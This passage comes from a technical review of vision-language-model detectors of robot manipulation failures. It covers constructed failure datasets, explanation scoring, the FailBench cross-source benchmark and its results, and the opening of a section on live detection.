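Guardian's detection rate also varied widely by type of failure. It caught 96% of the cases in which nothing had changed, 89% of imprecise grasps or pushes, 86% of grippers that did not close and 85% of wrong objects. But it caught only 61% of cases in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state, such as a peg resting on the rim of its hole. In one example, Guardian correctly reported that a pot had moved to the right-hand burner but missed that it was above the burner instead of below it.

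Pacaud and colleagues also had a person read 300 of Guardian's reasoning traces. The verdict always agreed with the analysis before it. In 68% to 93% of wrong verdicts, depending on the dataset, the first mistake was in the description of the images. Less often, Guardian described the images correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

### A sensible action, but the wrong one: I-FailSense

*I-FailSense* focuses on actions that make sense but do not match the instruction. The researchers created these examples by pairing successful recordings with the instruction for a different task in the same category. For example, a recording of a robot lifting a blue block becomes a failure to lift the red one, and a recording of a cube being turned to the right becomes a failure to turn it left. Because both instructions call for the same type of movement, the model has to check which object moved, or in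 which direction. Half of the examples keep their original instruction and count as successes.

The main dataset comes from CALVIN, a simulated environment with 34 tasks in six categories such as lifting, pushing and rotating. Each task has around 150 demonstrations and 11 differently worded instructions. The base model is PaliGemma2-mix, a VLM with three billion parameters. It receives the recording as a single image made up of several frames.

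The researchers first use LoRA to fine-tune the VLM to answer "success" or "fail". They then freeze it and train three small classifiers that use internal features from different depths of the VLM's language model. The final verdict is a vote in which each classifier counts once and the VLM counts twice, so the VLM's answer stands unless all three classifiers disagree with it.

On new CALVIN examples seen from one camera, accuracy rose from 0.47 for the untrained model to 0.86 after the first training stage and 0.91 after the second. Without training on failures, GPT-4o scored 0.58 and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored 0.68. Based on the reported precision and recall, the finished model missed about 13% of failures and raised false alarms on about 6% of successes. This is a strong result on subtle errors, but the training and test examples came from the same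 simulator and were constructed in the same way.

The researchers also tested whether the model could detect other kinds of failure, such as slips and missed grasps. The AHA dataset was not public, so they followed its recipe to make 400 failures in RLBench. Their model detected 89% of them, which they compare with the 70% that Duan and colleagues reported for AHA. They conclude that a model trained to spot mismatched instructions also learns to spot failed movements. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different test sets. All 400 examples were failures, so the test could not reveal false alarms.

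A test on 276 real-robot demonstrations from the DROID dataset, half of them successes, suggests that this omission matters. The model trained only on CALVIN had an accuracy of 0.62 with two cameras. Judging by its precision and recall, it caught 127 of the 138 failures but also labelled 94 of the 138 successes as failures. A model that predicts failure this often in unfamiliar settings would do well on any test made up entirely of failures, so the 89% may reflect this tendency as much as an understanding of slips and missed grasps.

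When the researchers trained the three classifiers on 6,000 DROID examples instead, accuracy rose to 0.74. Qwen2.5-VL, which has more than twice as many parameters, scored 0.75 without any training on failures. Training the classifiers on a mixture of simulated data from CALVIN and real data from DROID gave only 0.68, worse than real data alone, whereas Pacaud and colleagues found the reverse. This may be because only the small classifiers were trained on the real data in this experiment, while the VLM beneath them had learned about failures solely from the simulator.

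### Traces of the construction procedure

Navasardyan and colleagues raise an objection that applies to all three datasets. When a program constructs a failure, the label depends on what the program did. If the program's changes leave a visible trace, a model can score well by recognising that trace while learning little about how to tell whether a robot has succeeded.

The Guardian examples that use the same image for "before" and "after" show how this could happen. A program that only checked whether the two images were identical would catch every one of them without knowing anything about robots. After a real attempt that achieves nothing, the arm will usually have moved a little and the object may have shifted, so Guardian's 96% on "no progress" failures is weak evidence of how well it detects real ones.

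Other traces are less obvious. In AHA's training data, a shifted keyframe could be up to half a metre out of place, whereas real grasps often miss by less than a centimetre. A scripted arm may also continue smoothly after an artificial slip, when a learned policy would hesitate or reach for the object again. Instructions rewritten by a language model may be worded differently from the human-written originals, and a VLM could learn to notice this without using the images. The CALVIN examples largely avoid that problem, because each wrong instruction is the right one for some other recording. But the robot in those examples always completes a purposeful movement, so none of them shows a near miss, such as a peg that stops just short of its hole.

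The evidence that models rely on such traces is indirect. When Navasardyan and colleagues ran Guardian on recordings from many sources, its balanced accuracy was 0.85 on the constructed BridgeData V2 failures. On the eleven sources unrelated to Guardian's own datasets, it averaged 0.60, below the 0.64 of the same InternVL3 model without failure training. Reliance on traces would explain this drop, but so would overfitting to particular cameras, scenes and tasks. In either case, a high score on failures built like the training data is a poor predictor of performance on other recordings.

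An even simpler shortcut, always answering "failure", can go unnoticed when most attempts in a test set are failures. RoboFAC, another VLM trained to detect failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts are failures, so this shortcut would do almost as well. Navasardyan and colleagues found that, on a balanced set of 30 failures and 30 successes, RoboFAC labelled all the failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the successes as failures.

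### Starting from failures that really happened

A newer approach, *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026), reuses real failures by transferring the arm's movement from a recorded failure to the opening scene of a successful recording. A world model, which predicts video from a starting image and a sequence of robot movements, then generates a video of what would happen. The same release of the gripper might drop an object on the table in one scene and into a box in another.

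The outcome in a generated video can differ from the one intended, so the researchers label each video by what it shows. Of the 75 generated clips in the main experiment, 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one. Human reviewers also removed about one in ten generated videos as unsuitable.

In the experiment, a two-armed robot had to pick up a reel of electronic components, pass it from one arm to the other and place it on a stack. The researchers trained a detector on 66 real episodes, with and without the 75 generated clips, and tested it on 74 real episodes from a separate session. Of these, 41 had no failures, and the other 33 had 36 failures in total.

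| Training data | Failures detected | Failure-free episodes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No training on this task | 25 of 36 | 41 of 41 |
| Real episodes | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| Real episodes and generated clips | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

The untrained detector found 69% of the failures but also raised an alarm in every episode without one, which shows again why tests need successes as well as failures. After training on the generated clips, the detector caught every slip and every dropped handover, and missed three of the 14 failed pickups. Average precision, which summarises performance over all possible alarm thresholds, rose from 0.41 to 0.51.

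Generated video may contain artefacts that a detector could learn to recognise, but doing so would have helped little in the test, which used only real recordings. The improvement was five more failures detected and five fewer false alarms on one robot and one task, and Santhosh and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. The method also needs some recorded failures to start from, whereas simulation needs none and can also test repairs. FailSafe, a system that Santhosh and colleagues discuss, pairs simulated failures with recovery actions and runs those actions in the simulator to check that they work.

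## Tests of whether the explanation is right

If a robot drops a peg while carrying it to a hole, a supervisor that outputs only "failed" gives the planner little information for recovering. A fuller answer would include which step failed (carrying the peg), why (the grip was too loose) and what would fix it (picking the peg up again and gripping it harder). A model can get one of these right and another wrong, so researchers score them separately.

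### Scoring the answers

The easiest question to score is which step failed. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) accepts a predicted time if it falls within a range marked in the dataset, and other tests offer a choice of steps. Some studies don't test this. In *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), the model already has the time of the failure, so its explanation score doesn't include errors in finding that time.

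Explanations are harder to score because many wordings can be correct. Liu and colleagues showed a reference explanation and the system's explanation to two groups of three people, and took the majority verdict. People recognise paraphrases, but rating is slow, and raters who compare two texts will not notice an error in the reference.

ROUGE-L automatically scores an explanation against a reference text by finding the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is 2L/(m + n). If the reference is "the gripper moved too far left", the wrong explanation "the gripper moved too far right" scores 0.83, while the correct "it overshot the peg on the left side" scores 0.29.

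A language model that compares the meanings of the two texts avoids this problem. But its rating depends on the reference, and it may favour answers in a familiar style. Some scoring schemes also average the scores for several qualities, such as relevance and completeness, so an explanation with the wrong cause can get partial credit.

Researchers can score a correction against a reference text too, or have the robot carry it out and see whether the task succeeds. The second test is better because several different fixes may work, and a plausible one may fail.

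### REFLECT: turning sensor data into text

Many later systems build on REFLECT or compare themselves with it. It analyses a run after the robot has finished. Its language model, GPT-4, works from text, so REFLECT first summarises the sensor data at three levels:

1. An object detector and a depth camera locate the objects at each moment, and simple rules determine how they relate. For example, one object is "inside" another if more than half of its measured points lie within the other's outer shape. An audio model labels sounds, such as running water or a falling object.
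2. REFLECT selects the moments when a relation changes, a sound starts or stops, or a subgoal ends, and writes a caption for each.
3. A shorter summary contains only what the robot observed at the end of each subgoal.

GPT-4 uses the short summary to check whether each subgoal succeeded. At the first failure, it receives all the captions up to that point and explains what happened. In one run, the robot tried to put a pot on a stove with nothing in its gripper. The captions showed that something had dropped eight seconds earlier, and GPT-4 correctly concluded that the robot had dropped the pot. If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, GPT-4 looks for a mistake in the plan, such as turning on the wrong burner. It then writes a correction plan from the explanation, the final scene and the goal.

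Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on 100 failures staged in a simulated kitchen and 30 that a person acted out by remotely controlling a real robot arm in a toy kitchen.

| Failures | Explained correctly | Located correctly | Task completed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, execution | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Simulated, planning | 84% | 81% | 81% |
| Real, execution | 69% | 94% | Not tested |
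| Real, planning | 79% | 79% | Not tested |

The simulated results assume perfect detection of objects and their states. The real-world results come from few cases, apparently 16 execution failures and 14 planning failures. Every run was a failure, so the test cannot measure the false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues also note that the method handles motor-control failures less well, because its summaries describe objects and their relations but include little detail about movement.

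### ARMOR: refining the answer over several rounds

A warehouse's logs can record automatically whether each transfer worked, but written explanations are expensive to collect. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a model called ARMOR to learn from many success-or-failure labels and fewer written explanations. For one warehouse, they trained it on 3,000 videos with only a label and 600 that also had an explanation.

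ARMOR adds a classifier to Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with seven billion parameters. The classifier gives the verdict and the language model writes the explanation. In each round, the model receives the video and its previous verdict and explanation, and produces new ones.

The model first learns to answer from the video alone. It then learns to give the verdict when shown the correct explanation, and the explanation when shown the correct verdict. Finally, it learns to refine its own answers over three rounds. Every example trains the verdict, but only those with a written explanation train the explanation.

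In use, ARMOR produces three answers in parallel, with some randomness, and refines each of them. It selects the one with the lowest value of

C = H_verdict + 0.1 · H_explanation

where H is entropy, which is low when the model assigns most of the probability to one option. It stops when the lowest C no longer falls, or after four rounds.

The table gives detection accuracy followed by the explanation score, for which another language model compared each explanation with the reference.

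| Test set | ARMOR | Ordinary fine-tuning, all examples | Ordinary fine-tuning, explained examples only | Claude 3.7 with three worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench (simulated) | 0.92 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.47 |
| ManiSkill (simulated) | 0.99 / 0.67 | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.40 |
| Sparrow (warehouse) | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.28 | 0.65 / 0.41 |
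| ARMBench (warehouse) | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.01 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

Qi and colleagues report gains of up to 30% in detection and up to 100% in explanation. The 100% figure is consistent with the results on Sparrow, where ARMOR's explanation score is about twice that of ordinary fine-tuning on all examples. ARMOR's lead over Claude is 24% on Sparrow but only 2% on ARMBench. The Sparrow footage is private, as Navasardyan and colleagues point out, so other researchers cannot check the Sparrow results.

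Half of each ARMOR test set consists of successes, so ARMOR's 0.99 on ManiSkill is better evidence than AHA's perfect score on failures from the same simulator.

Refinement mainly improves the explanation. On RLBench, the explanation score rose from 0.48 before refinement to 0.68 after one round and 0.72 after three, while the time per answer grew from 8 to 11 seconds on eight data-centre chips. A version with the separate classifier but no refinement already detected failures with an accuracy of 0.90. Having more videos with written explanations also improved the explanation score. On ARMBench, it was 0.43 with 100 such videos and 0.83 with about 1,500.

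### Failure categories and suggested corrections

In *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to name the type of failure and suggest a correction. They distinguish six types: a skipped step, a wrong object, a wrong position, a wrong orientation, a poor grasp and bad timing. The model can give a high-level correction that lists the subtasks needed to recover, or a low-level one that describes how to move the gripper.

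On simulated tasks, the model's average score across all question types was 82 to 85, depending on the kind of task, compared with 42 to 62 for GPT-4o. On real videos, which its training did not include, its lead was smaller, with a score of 69 compared with 66. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations and corrections, which people then checked, so GPT-4o's style may have influenced the scores.

*Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents ViFailback, which supplements text with symbols drawn on video frames. Annotators drew, for example, a coloured arrow to show which way the gripper should move or a crosshair on the correct object. The dataset contains 5,202 real attempts by a two-armed robot, most of them failures. Its four failure categories are planning errors, a wrong gripper pose, a wrong gripper opening and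 human interference.

The results show how far apart detecting and locating a failure can be:

| Model | Failure detected | Failed subtask identified | Failure type identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 14% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 33% | 41% |
| ViFailback-8B | 98% | 93% | 91% |

The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because 87% of the attempts in the full dataset are failures. Zeng and colleagues also trained their model, ViFailback-8B, on other recordings of most of the test tasks. Navasardyan and colleagues found that ViFailback-8B and RoboFAC both scored close to chance on data from other sources.

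When Zeng and colleagues showed ViFailback-8B the key frame and offered a choice of movements, it chose the right correction 96% of the time. When it had to find the failure itself and write out the correction, its score fell to 65%. GPT-4o's score fell from 43% to 19%. Part of the drop may come from the change to open-ended answers, but a supervisor on a working robot also has to find the failure itself.

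### Does a right explanation lead to a right fix?

Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT's explanations directly by having GPT-4 write correction plans with and without them. In simulation, adding the explanation raised the share of tasks completed from 42% to 79% after execution failures and from 56% to 81% after planning failures. In one case, a cup was blocking the coffee machine, and GPT-4 planned to move the cup first when it had the explanation but repeated the original plan when it didn't.

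Better explanations did not always lead to better fixes. Liu and colleagues tested two simpler versions of REFLECT on the simulated execution failures. One used only the short summary of subgoals, and it explained 77% of the failures correctly but fixed 51%. The other had a language model condense the sensor data, and it explained 56% correctly but fixed 65%. So the first version explained at least a quarter of the failures correctly without fixing them, and the second fixed some that it had explained wrongly. A correct explanation can be too vague to act on, and a planner that sees the final scene can sometimes find a fix without knowing the cause.

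These fixes were also easy to carry out because the simulated robot had ready-made actions such as "pick up". A learned policy has to turn advice into movement, so the form of the advice matters. In Ye and colleagues' robot experiments, low-level corrections led to success within five attempts in 61% of trials, compared with 50% for high-level corrections from the same model. The policy usually moved in the direction indicated but responded poorly to exact distances.

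Kwon and colleagues found that the size and timing of a correction were crucial. In their simulated tests on familiar tasks, a person watched a failure and corrected the frozen policy with one sentence, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". These corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures. GPT-5 mini watched the same videos and wrote corrections in the same format, but recovered none in up to ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues did not score its diagnoses separately, so some may also have been wrong.

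In only about a quarter of the failing instructions in their wider test did the policy choose the right target but make a movement of the wrong size. In the others, it misunderstood the task, chose the wrong object or abandoned a later step, which this kind of adjustment could not fix. Even an accurate correction may not help a policy that cannot use it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* that 44 of 50 sampled corrections matched the real failure, yet corrected attempts succeeded less often than plain retries.

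### Does the explanation reflect what the model saw?

A model can reach the right verdict but give a plausible, false reason for it. In one ARMBench video, a book's cover came off while the robot was moving the book. ARMOR correctly classified the transfer as a failure but first attributed it to a collision and then, after refinement, to delivery to the wrong place, which was no more accurate. Low entropy does not rule out such errors, because a model can be confident and wrong.

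The explanation may contradict the verdict. In one example from Qi and colleagues, the original Qwen2.5-VL wrote that the object was not visible and inferred from the arm's posture that the transfer had succeeded, but then gave a verdict of failure. In other cases the model misreads the image. Pacaud and colleagues show examples in which Guardian did not detect that an object was upside down or failed to compare the heights of two items. Navasardyan and colleagues found that wrong verdicts tended to come with more reasoning, so a longer explanation is not necessarily better.

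Removing some of the evidence can test whether an explanation depends on it. When Liu and colleagues removed sound from REFLECT, the share of real execution failures it explained correctly fell from 69% to 50%. When they replaced its detailed captions with generic ones, such as "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen", the share fell to 6%. REFLECT's explanations of these failures therefore depended on what its sensors recorded. It still explained 36% of planning failures correctly with the generic captions, probably because the written plan alone can reveal a mistake.

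### Explanations for people

An explanation may help a person who has to assist a robot, even if the robot's policy cannot use it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed 70 non-experts a simulated robot that failed to fetch objects in a kitchen, and asked them to identify the cause and a solution. Naming only the failed action, as in "Robot could not find the object", helped little. Adding the circumstances, for example that the object was hidden from view, helped people identify the cause. Explanations that combined the circumstances with the robot's last successful action worked best overall.

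In a second study with 41 people, Das and colleagues found no significant difference between explanations from a small trained model and ones they had scripted. Each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Participants selected solutions but did not repair anything.

In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues had people fill a shelf together with a robot that explained its failures and how to resolve them. Whether people resolved a failure depended on its type and on how detailed the explanation was. Their satisfaction with an explanation also depended on what the robot had told them earlier.

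In *REX* (2024), 162 people in an online study reported more trust and satisfaction when a robot automatically repaired its failures and explained them. Because the robot did both, this result does not isolate the effect of the explanation. A further in-person study of 24 people found that the appropriate repair and explanation depended on the type and severity of the risk.

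## One test across fourteen sources of robot recordings

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from recordings that resemble the detector's training data. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, points out that a learned judge takes few resources to query but is only as credible as its ability to generalise beyond that data. Navasardyan and colleagues tested this ability with FailBench, published in September 2026. They showed 13 VLM-based detectors the same 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the robot succeeded in each.

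### How the test works

Twelve of the sources show real arms and two are simulated. Navasardyan and colleagues took between 30 and 300 attempts from each, usually with roughly equal numbers of failures and successes. About 75% of the failures occurred naturally, while a policy or a remote operator was trying to succeed. People staged the rest or constructed them from successful recordings. Six of the real sources come from datasets built for purposes other than failure detection.

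Four sources matter most below. RH20T shows people guiding robot arms through 15 kinds of skill. ArmnetBench shows policies running on low-cost SO-101 arms, and FailBench includes only the attempts by π0.5, the most successful of those policies. In PhAIL, policies move items from one bin to another. REASSEMBLE shows a person using an arm to assemble and take apart small components on a standard test board.

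A detector receives the instruction and images from one to three cameras, usually as video. Its score is the mean of its balanced accuracies on 13 sources, so large sources count no more than small ones. The fourteenth source, the 30 real recordings released with REFLECT, contains only failures. Navasardyan and colleagues report the share of these failures that each detector caught, but leave that share out of the average.

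### General-purpose models against specialists

Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, 0.77, which means roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma-4-31B, an open model also from Google, scored 0.75 and was slightly ahead of Gemini when every attempt counted equally. GPT-4o and the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL both scored 0.69. The best specialist, Guardian, scored 0.63, below every general-purpose model except the smallest, a two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that scored 0.53.

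This ranking mixes the effect of training with that of size, since Gemma has about four times as many parameters as Guardian. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore also ran the model from which each specialist had been fine-tuned, with the same prompt and images:

| Specialist | Its score | Score of its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
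| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

RoboReward is a model that rates robot videos to provide a training signal, and FailSense is the detector from *I-FailSense*. All five specialists did worse than their base models. Three lost between 4 and 9 percentage points, and the other two differences were negligible. FailSense and its base model both scored close to chance.

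Guardian nearly tied with its base model overall. It beat the base model by 16 points on UR5-Fail and by 29 on the constructed BridgeData V2 failures, both of which come from Guardian's own developers, but trailed it on average across the other sources. RoboFAC-7B did worse than its base model even on recordings from its own dataset (0.53 against 0.68), because it labelled nearly everything a failure.

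Using a single prompt for all models may put specialists at a disadvantage if they learned to answer a differently worded question. Navasardyan and colleagues checked this where they could. Guardian scored 0.74 on UR5-Fail, close to its published 0.77, and matched its published 0.85 on BridgeData V2. RoboFAC-7B's results also agreed with its published accuracy once they adjusted for the high share of failures in its original test. FailBench contains no recordings from the datasets of ViFailback or FailSense, so the prompt is a greater concern for those two models. AHA and ARMOR were not among the 13 detectors, and the result may not hold for them.

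*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reached a similar result with a larger model and more varied data, fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter VLM on 52,598 recordings. On SO-101 arms in a setting that also appears in the training data, fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2%. On 459 recordings from laboratories and robots outside the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model scored 78.2% and the base model scored 79.4% with identical images. Training on failures can therefore help someone who runs one kind of robot in one place and has labelled recordings from it, but it has not yet produced a detector that works better than its base model on unfamiliar robots.

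### Visible movement and small contacts

Scores vary more between sources than between the leading models. The first two columns of scores below are for the two best detectors, and the last is the average over all 13:

| Source | What the robot does | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | All detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Tasks with staged failures | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL | Moves items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
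| UR5-Fail | Picks, places and pushes objects | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| ArmnetBench | Stacks, inserts, clips and folds | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| RH20T | 15 kinds of skill | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE | Assembles small parts | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the best detectors nearly solve cases where an object's visible movement settles the outcome, but that detectors perform near chance when the outcome depends on fine contact. The clearest example of this difficulty is REASSEMBLE, whose recordings show single actions such as aligning, twisting, pulling or releasing a part. No detector scored above 0.60 on it in the main comparison.

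The evidence for near-perfect judgement of visible movement is thinner. The RoboFAC sample has only 60 attempts. In PhAIL, 61 of the 67 failures ran out of time and only 13 attempts succeeded, so a few verdicts can change the score considerably. The low scores on RH20T show that the difficulty extends beyond assembly. Navasardyan and colleagues did not label each attempt by whether movement or contact decided it, so they could not measure the distinction directly.

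It is also unclear why assembly is so hard. FailBench suggests that a detector may need to know the particular board, or that the parts are too small. Camera images can be enough in some cases. Du and colleagues' detector judged gear insertion well even from a new camera position, although it had learned from a very large set of labelled demonstrations with those gears. Force sensors might also help, but the detectors did not receive the force or sound recordings that four of the FailBench sources include.

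In the errors that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected, detectors usually detected when a robot had handled the wrong object. But *CriticHack* (2026) reports that Robometer, a model that scores robot videos, did poorly on this kind of failure. Overall, a randomly chosen success had an 81% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure. When the failure involved the wrong object, the chance was only 37%, which is worse than random guessing.

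### A bias towards success

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning that Gemma generated before its wrong verdicts. The reasoning often identified the uncertain point, but Gemma still answered "success". In one recording, a toy lies at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's reasoning included both possibilities, that the toy was in the drawer or just in front of it, but Gemma judged the attempt successful without resolving which was true. In another recording, Gemma relied on one camera's view, in which grapes appear to be between the gripper's fingers, although two other cameras show them still on the table.

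Some of the reasoning also describes things that are not in the images. In one REFLECT recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl is empty in every later frame, but Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly inside it.

These examples come from an informal reading of one model's output. On the REFLECT recordings, Gemini caught only 12 of the 30 failures and Gemma caught 22. Other research also found that VLMs miss failures. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that control robots, describes a VLM observer that accepted 61 of 101 failed runs in simulation. In another system, the VLM judge agreed with the true outcome at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints, and all of its errors were missed failures. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, however, lean heavily towards answering "failure".

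The direction of the bias affects whether a supervisor is useful. Suppose one detector catches 64% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes, while another catches 90% and raises false alarms on 36%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.77. With the theory section's values for the repair chance (0.6) and the damage from a false alarm (0.3), the first detector improves any step that succeeds less than about 93% of the time, while the second helps only below about 83%. A supervisor that leans towards "success" is therefore safer with a good policy, though it repairs fewer of a poor policy's failures.

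A judge can also become less reliable as the policy improves. In a simulated experiment by Li and colleagues, tuning a controller reduced how often it failed by leaving the object hovering over a tray, from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. The share of these failures that a fixed VLM judge accepted rose from 31% to 50%, because in a larger share of the remaining failures the object was below the tray's rim, where the judge usually missed the error.

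More reasoning does not seem to remove the bias. Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters of reasoning before wrong verdicts and 1,464 before correct ones. This does not show that reasoning causes errors, since harder cases probably prompt longer reasoning, but too little reasoning does not explain the errors either.

Rewording a VLM's prompt can make it accept fewer failures but also recognise fewer successes. In a test that Li and colleagues cite, a VLM accepted 26.1% of failed clips. With a reworded prompt it accepted none, but recognised only 68.8% of the successes. The wording of the task instructions also affects the verdict. When researchers changed individual words in the instructions for 613 real-robot recordings, GPT-5.1 rated the same recording a failure under one wording and a success under another in 15.3% of cases.

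### Why voting helps little

Navasardyan and colleagues found that a majority vote among the three best detectors scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On assembly the vote scored only 0.55. Voting should correct many mistakes if detectors make different ones, and the overlap between their mistakes suggested that it could help. To measure overlap, they divided the number of attempts that both detectors in a pair judged wrongly by the number that at least one judged wrongly. The average over all pairs was 0.28.

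An overlap of 0.28 is higher than independent errors would produce. For Gemini and Gemma, independent errors would give an overlap of about 0.14, but the measured overlap was 0.27. All three of the best detectors were wrong on 134 attempts, compared with about 40 if their errors were independent. The same attempts are largely hard for every good detector, and a vote cannot correct an error that most of them make. With independent errors, the vote would have scored about 0.83.

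### Cropping to the region that decides the outcome

Navasardyan and colleagues had more success with changing what the detector looks at. The decisive detail often occupies a small part of an image that shows the whole workspace, so they added a step that finds it:

1. A VLM receives the instruction and four frames spread over the attempt, but not the outcome.
2. It returns one rectangle around the area that should settle whether the attempt worked, such as the hole and the end of the peg.
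3. A program crops the images from fixed cameras to that rectangle. It leaves images from wrist cameras and other moving cameras whole.
4. The detector judges the cropped images with the same prompt and settings as before.

With Gemini in both roles, the average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, an imbalance that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0015).

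Half of the net improvement came from one simulated source, SimplerEnv, where cropping corrected 58 wrong verdicts and made 26 correct ones wrong. On the other twelve sources, the counts were 165 and 134, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Scores fell by 4 points or more on PhAIL and on BridgeData V2. The method is easy to add because it needs no training, but anyone using it should first test it on recordings from their own robot.

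The gain from cropping also depends on which model chooses the rectangles and which judges the images. When Gemma judged images cropped to Gemini's rectangles, its average rose from 0.768 to 0.787, but it gained nothing on SimplerEnv. When Gemma also chose the rectangles, its average was 0.775. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, Gemma scored 0.75 on uncropped images in the main comparison and 0.77 here.

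Blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, with a score of 0.784. Enlarging the cropped image to the original size gave only 0.774. Cropping therefore seems to help mainly by removing distractions. It helped little with contact, raising Gemini's score on REASSEMBLE only from 0.57 to 0.59. The best REASSEMBLE score in any of these experiments was 0.65, from Gemma with the surroundings blacked out.

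### Limits of the test

FailBench measures only how well a detector judges a recording of an attempt after the attempt has ended. It does not test whether the detector can find a fault in a plan, raise an alarm in time, explain a failure or choose a recovery. All the robots are tabletop arms with two-finger grippers, and only 98 attempts use two arms.

Parts of the test are probably easier than real use because Navasardyan and colleagues left out borderline outcomes, such as partial progress, from several sources. Such outcomes can be common. When a person labelled 200 publicly shared robot recordings for Chen, 65 were too ambiguous to call a success or a failure.

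Some of the labels may also be wrong, which would make detectors look worse than they are. In one source of kitchen tasks, a single anomalous moment gets the whole attempt labelled a failure, and a detector that judges only the final scene could reasonably disagree. In the simulated sources, a rule in the simulator decides whether an attempt succeeded. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 61 faults in such rules across three other simulators. One rule counted a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper still held it 21 cm above. Correcting the faults changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a policy's attempts.

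### Newer models and replies

FailBench's best detector is no longer among the strongest available models, but there appear to be no published FailBench scores for newer ones. In November 2026, Li and colleagues still gave 0.77 as the best result. The closest substitute is the study by Chen, which tested newer models on recordings from two of the same sources. The samples and camera views differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable:

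| Model | ArmnetBench | Robometer's unfamiliar laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Best detector in FailBench | 78% | 83% |

The newer models' much higher scores on ArmnetBench may reflect real progress, but Chen's sample includes failures by weaker policies, which are probably easier to recognise than those of π0.5. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 96.3% on 80 attempts at unclipping a cable or placing a ring on a peg, so they can judge at least some tasks that require precise placement. The second column shows no similar advance, although FailBench's version of that source is cleaner because it excludes one robot with a moving camera and Navasardyan and colleagues checked its labels by hand. None of these results shows how newer models would perform on the small parts in REASSEMBLE.

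The developers of the specialist detectors do not appear to have published a reply. The computer vision conference WACV 2027 has accepted the Guardian paper by Pacaud and colleagues. The paper's results on UR5-Fail are compatible with those of FailBench, where Guardian also clearly beat its base model on those recordings. The disagreement is about how far such results generalise. Guardian caught only 9 of the 30 real REFLECT failures in FailBench, although its developers had reported good accuracy on recordings from the same dataset. This may be partly because Guardian was trained to judge single steps from images taken before and after, whereas FailBench presents each REFLECT recording as a whole episode.

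## Tests of detection while the robot is still moving

The detection tests so far mostly used recordings of finished attempts. A supervisor that monitors a moving robot has less evidence, because the outcome is not yet visible. For example, a peg halfway to the hole looks much the same whether it will go in or end up on the rim.

The supervisor also has less time. If the arm moves at 10 centimetres per second and an answer takes two seconds, the arm travels 20 centimetres before the answer arrives. Studies of live detection therefore report whether and when the alarm came.

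Repeated checks also give a supervisor more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check wrongly reports a failure 2% of the time and the errors are independent, 45% of successful runs with 30 checks will have at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the figure, but a low error rate per check can still be too high for a whole run. The studies below count a successful run as a false alarm if the detector reports a failure at any point. These false alarms do the most harm to a good policy, because more of its runs are successful.

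### Sentinel: a fast check and a slow one

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, an early hybrid that combines two detectors because policies fail in different ways. Some become erratic, for example jerking between two plans and hitting a box. Others move smoothly but make no progress or put an object in the wrong place.

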